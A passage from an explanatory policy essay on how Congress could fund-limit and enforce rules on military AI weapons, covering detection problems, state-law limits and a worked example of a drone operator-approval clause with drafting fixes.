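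Congress can put some pressure on an official who won't answer its committees by withholding money. After the strikes on alleged drug boats, it used the fiscal 2026 defense act to withhold a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until he gave the armed services committees "unedited video" of the strikes. The House passed the bill 312–112, according to Air Force Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release*. Both parties were willing to do this, but the penalty is mild for a department that spends about a trillion dollars a year. Congress could apply much more pressure by withholding money for the weapon in dispute.

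### Why breaches are hard to prove

Many details of military AI will be classified. Cleared auditors and committee members can see some of them, but a member who learns of a breach of the limits may be unable to tell the public or even most colleagues. In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and judges sometimes dismiss a case that cannot proceed without that evidence.

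Software also changes faster than auditors work. If a drone kills the wrong people in January and GAO examines it in September, the drone may by then run different software with a different AI model. Unless the Pentagon has kept the January version and a record of its settings, nobody can reliably reconstruct what the drone did. An update can also remove a safeguard that reviewers relied on when they approved the weapon, without changing how the drone looks.

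A vague rule makes both problems worse, because even an investigator with all the records needs a clear standard to compare them with. The National Science Foundation, one of the agencies in GAO's compilation, reported itself for spending $38,666.73 on equipment for its director's office without telling Congress. The law required notice for spending above $5,000, so the agency could hardly deny the violation. If Congress had instead allowed an "appropriate" amount, the agency probably would not have reported itself.

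### What states can do

States have little power over the military itself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A related rule, intergovernmental immunity, bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not require a postal driver to get a state driver's license. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), it unanimously rejected a state law that made workers' compensation easier to claim, because the law covered only people working for federal contractors at a nuclear site.

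California could not forbid the Air Force to use AI for targeting, or penalize a company for selling models to the Pentagon. It could apply general safety rules to every AI developer, including those with military customers, as long as the rules did not conflict with federal law. States can set rules for their own police and for National Guard troops under the governor's command. They can also refuse to let their employees help federal agencies, because the federal government may not order state officials to carry out its programs.

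States may have more influence over surveillance because data brokers are private businesses. A 2024 Maryland law bars the companies it covers from selling sensitive data, including precise locations. If a broker may not sell such records to anyone, the Pentagon security office cannot buy them from that broker. The government might argue that the law obstructs federal intelligence work, but a rule that treats every buyer alike would be easier to defend than one aimed at the Pentagon. Congress could still override the state law.

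### Following one clause from passage to breach

A bill barring the use of funds to field a weapon that selects and engages people without operator approval would need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If the president vetoed it, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, assuming every member voted.

Congress failed to override Trump's vetoes of war powers resolutions, but it overrode his veto of the fiscal 2021 National Defense Authorization Act by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. Members of both parties wanted the parts of that bill he hadn't objected to. A clause limiting military uses of AI would have its best chance inside a similar bill, although a veto threat might persuade negotiators to drop it before the final vote.

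If the president signs a bill but writes that he will interpret one of its clauses consistently with his authority as commander in chief, Pentagon lawyers may take that as permission to read the clause narrowly. If the clause bans fielding a weapon, they would have a weak constitutional argument for ignoring it.

The clause has no waiver. Its sponsors might have to add one to win votes, and a broad "national security" waiver could make the ban optional. But without any exception, a president could repeat the Bergdahl defense in an emergency.

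The Army then fields a drone that prompts an operator to approve each human target before it attacks. A later software update adds a setting for use when an enemy is jamming the data link. With the setting on, the drone attacks if the operator does not answer within ten seconds. A battalion turns the setting on.

Pentagon lawyers could defend this by arguing that an operator who approved the mission had approved its attacks, or that the Army had "fielded" the drone lawfully before the update. If the update came free with the contract, they could add that it used no funds, although Cobb's reasoning about staff salaries suggests otherwise. They could also argue that the drone that hunts tanks selects vehicles, not the people inside.

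Once the clause is law, it is most likely to fail because violations go undetected. An observer on the ground cannot tell whether an operator pressed a button or let ten seconds pass. Only the battalion, the manufacturer and perhaps a few testers know, and all of them have reasons to keep quiet. The incident records in section 1647 of the Senate's defense bill would help if Congress enacted the section, but someone outside the program would still have to read them.

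If a sergeant did report the setting to the inspector general or a committee, Congress could hold a hearing and ask GAO for a decision. GAO usually takes more than eight months to decide important cases. The Pentagon could disagree with the decision, and the Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute. Members of Congress who sued would probably lack standing, and the soldiers who used the drone might lack it too. The most realistic remedy would be to cut off money for the drone in the next spending bill, which would require another majority and perhaps another fight over a veto.

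Better drafting could remove several of these defenses in advance:

| Weak point | Wording that would help |
|---|---|
| "Field" | Cover any operational use, including trials and prototypes, and any update that changes how approval works |
| "People" | Add vehicles and buildings likely to contain people |
| "Operator approval" | Require a deliberate action for each target, and state that silence or approval of a mission does not count |
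| "No funds" | Cover money from every source, including salaries, in this and later years |
| A waiver | Limit it to one weapon and a short period, with a named official's signature and notice to Congress before use |
| Detection | Require the Pentagon to keep every software version and a log of each approval, give GAO and the inspector general access, and protect people who report violations |

Stricter wording would cost votes. The definition of "people" would stop the tank-hunting drone, which many members may want the Army to have.

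Congress could also withhold funds for each weapon until the Pentagon's director of operational testing certified that the approval step worked, and require a new certification after any update that affected that step. GAO could not do the certifying, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. The president could fire a test director who refused to certify, but Congress would know why the funds were still frozen.
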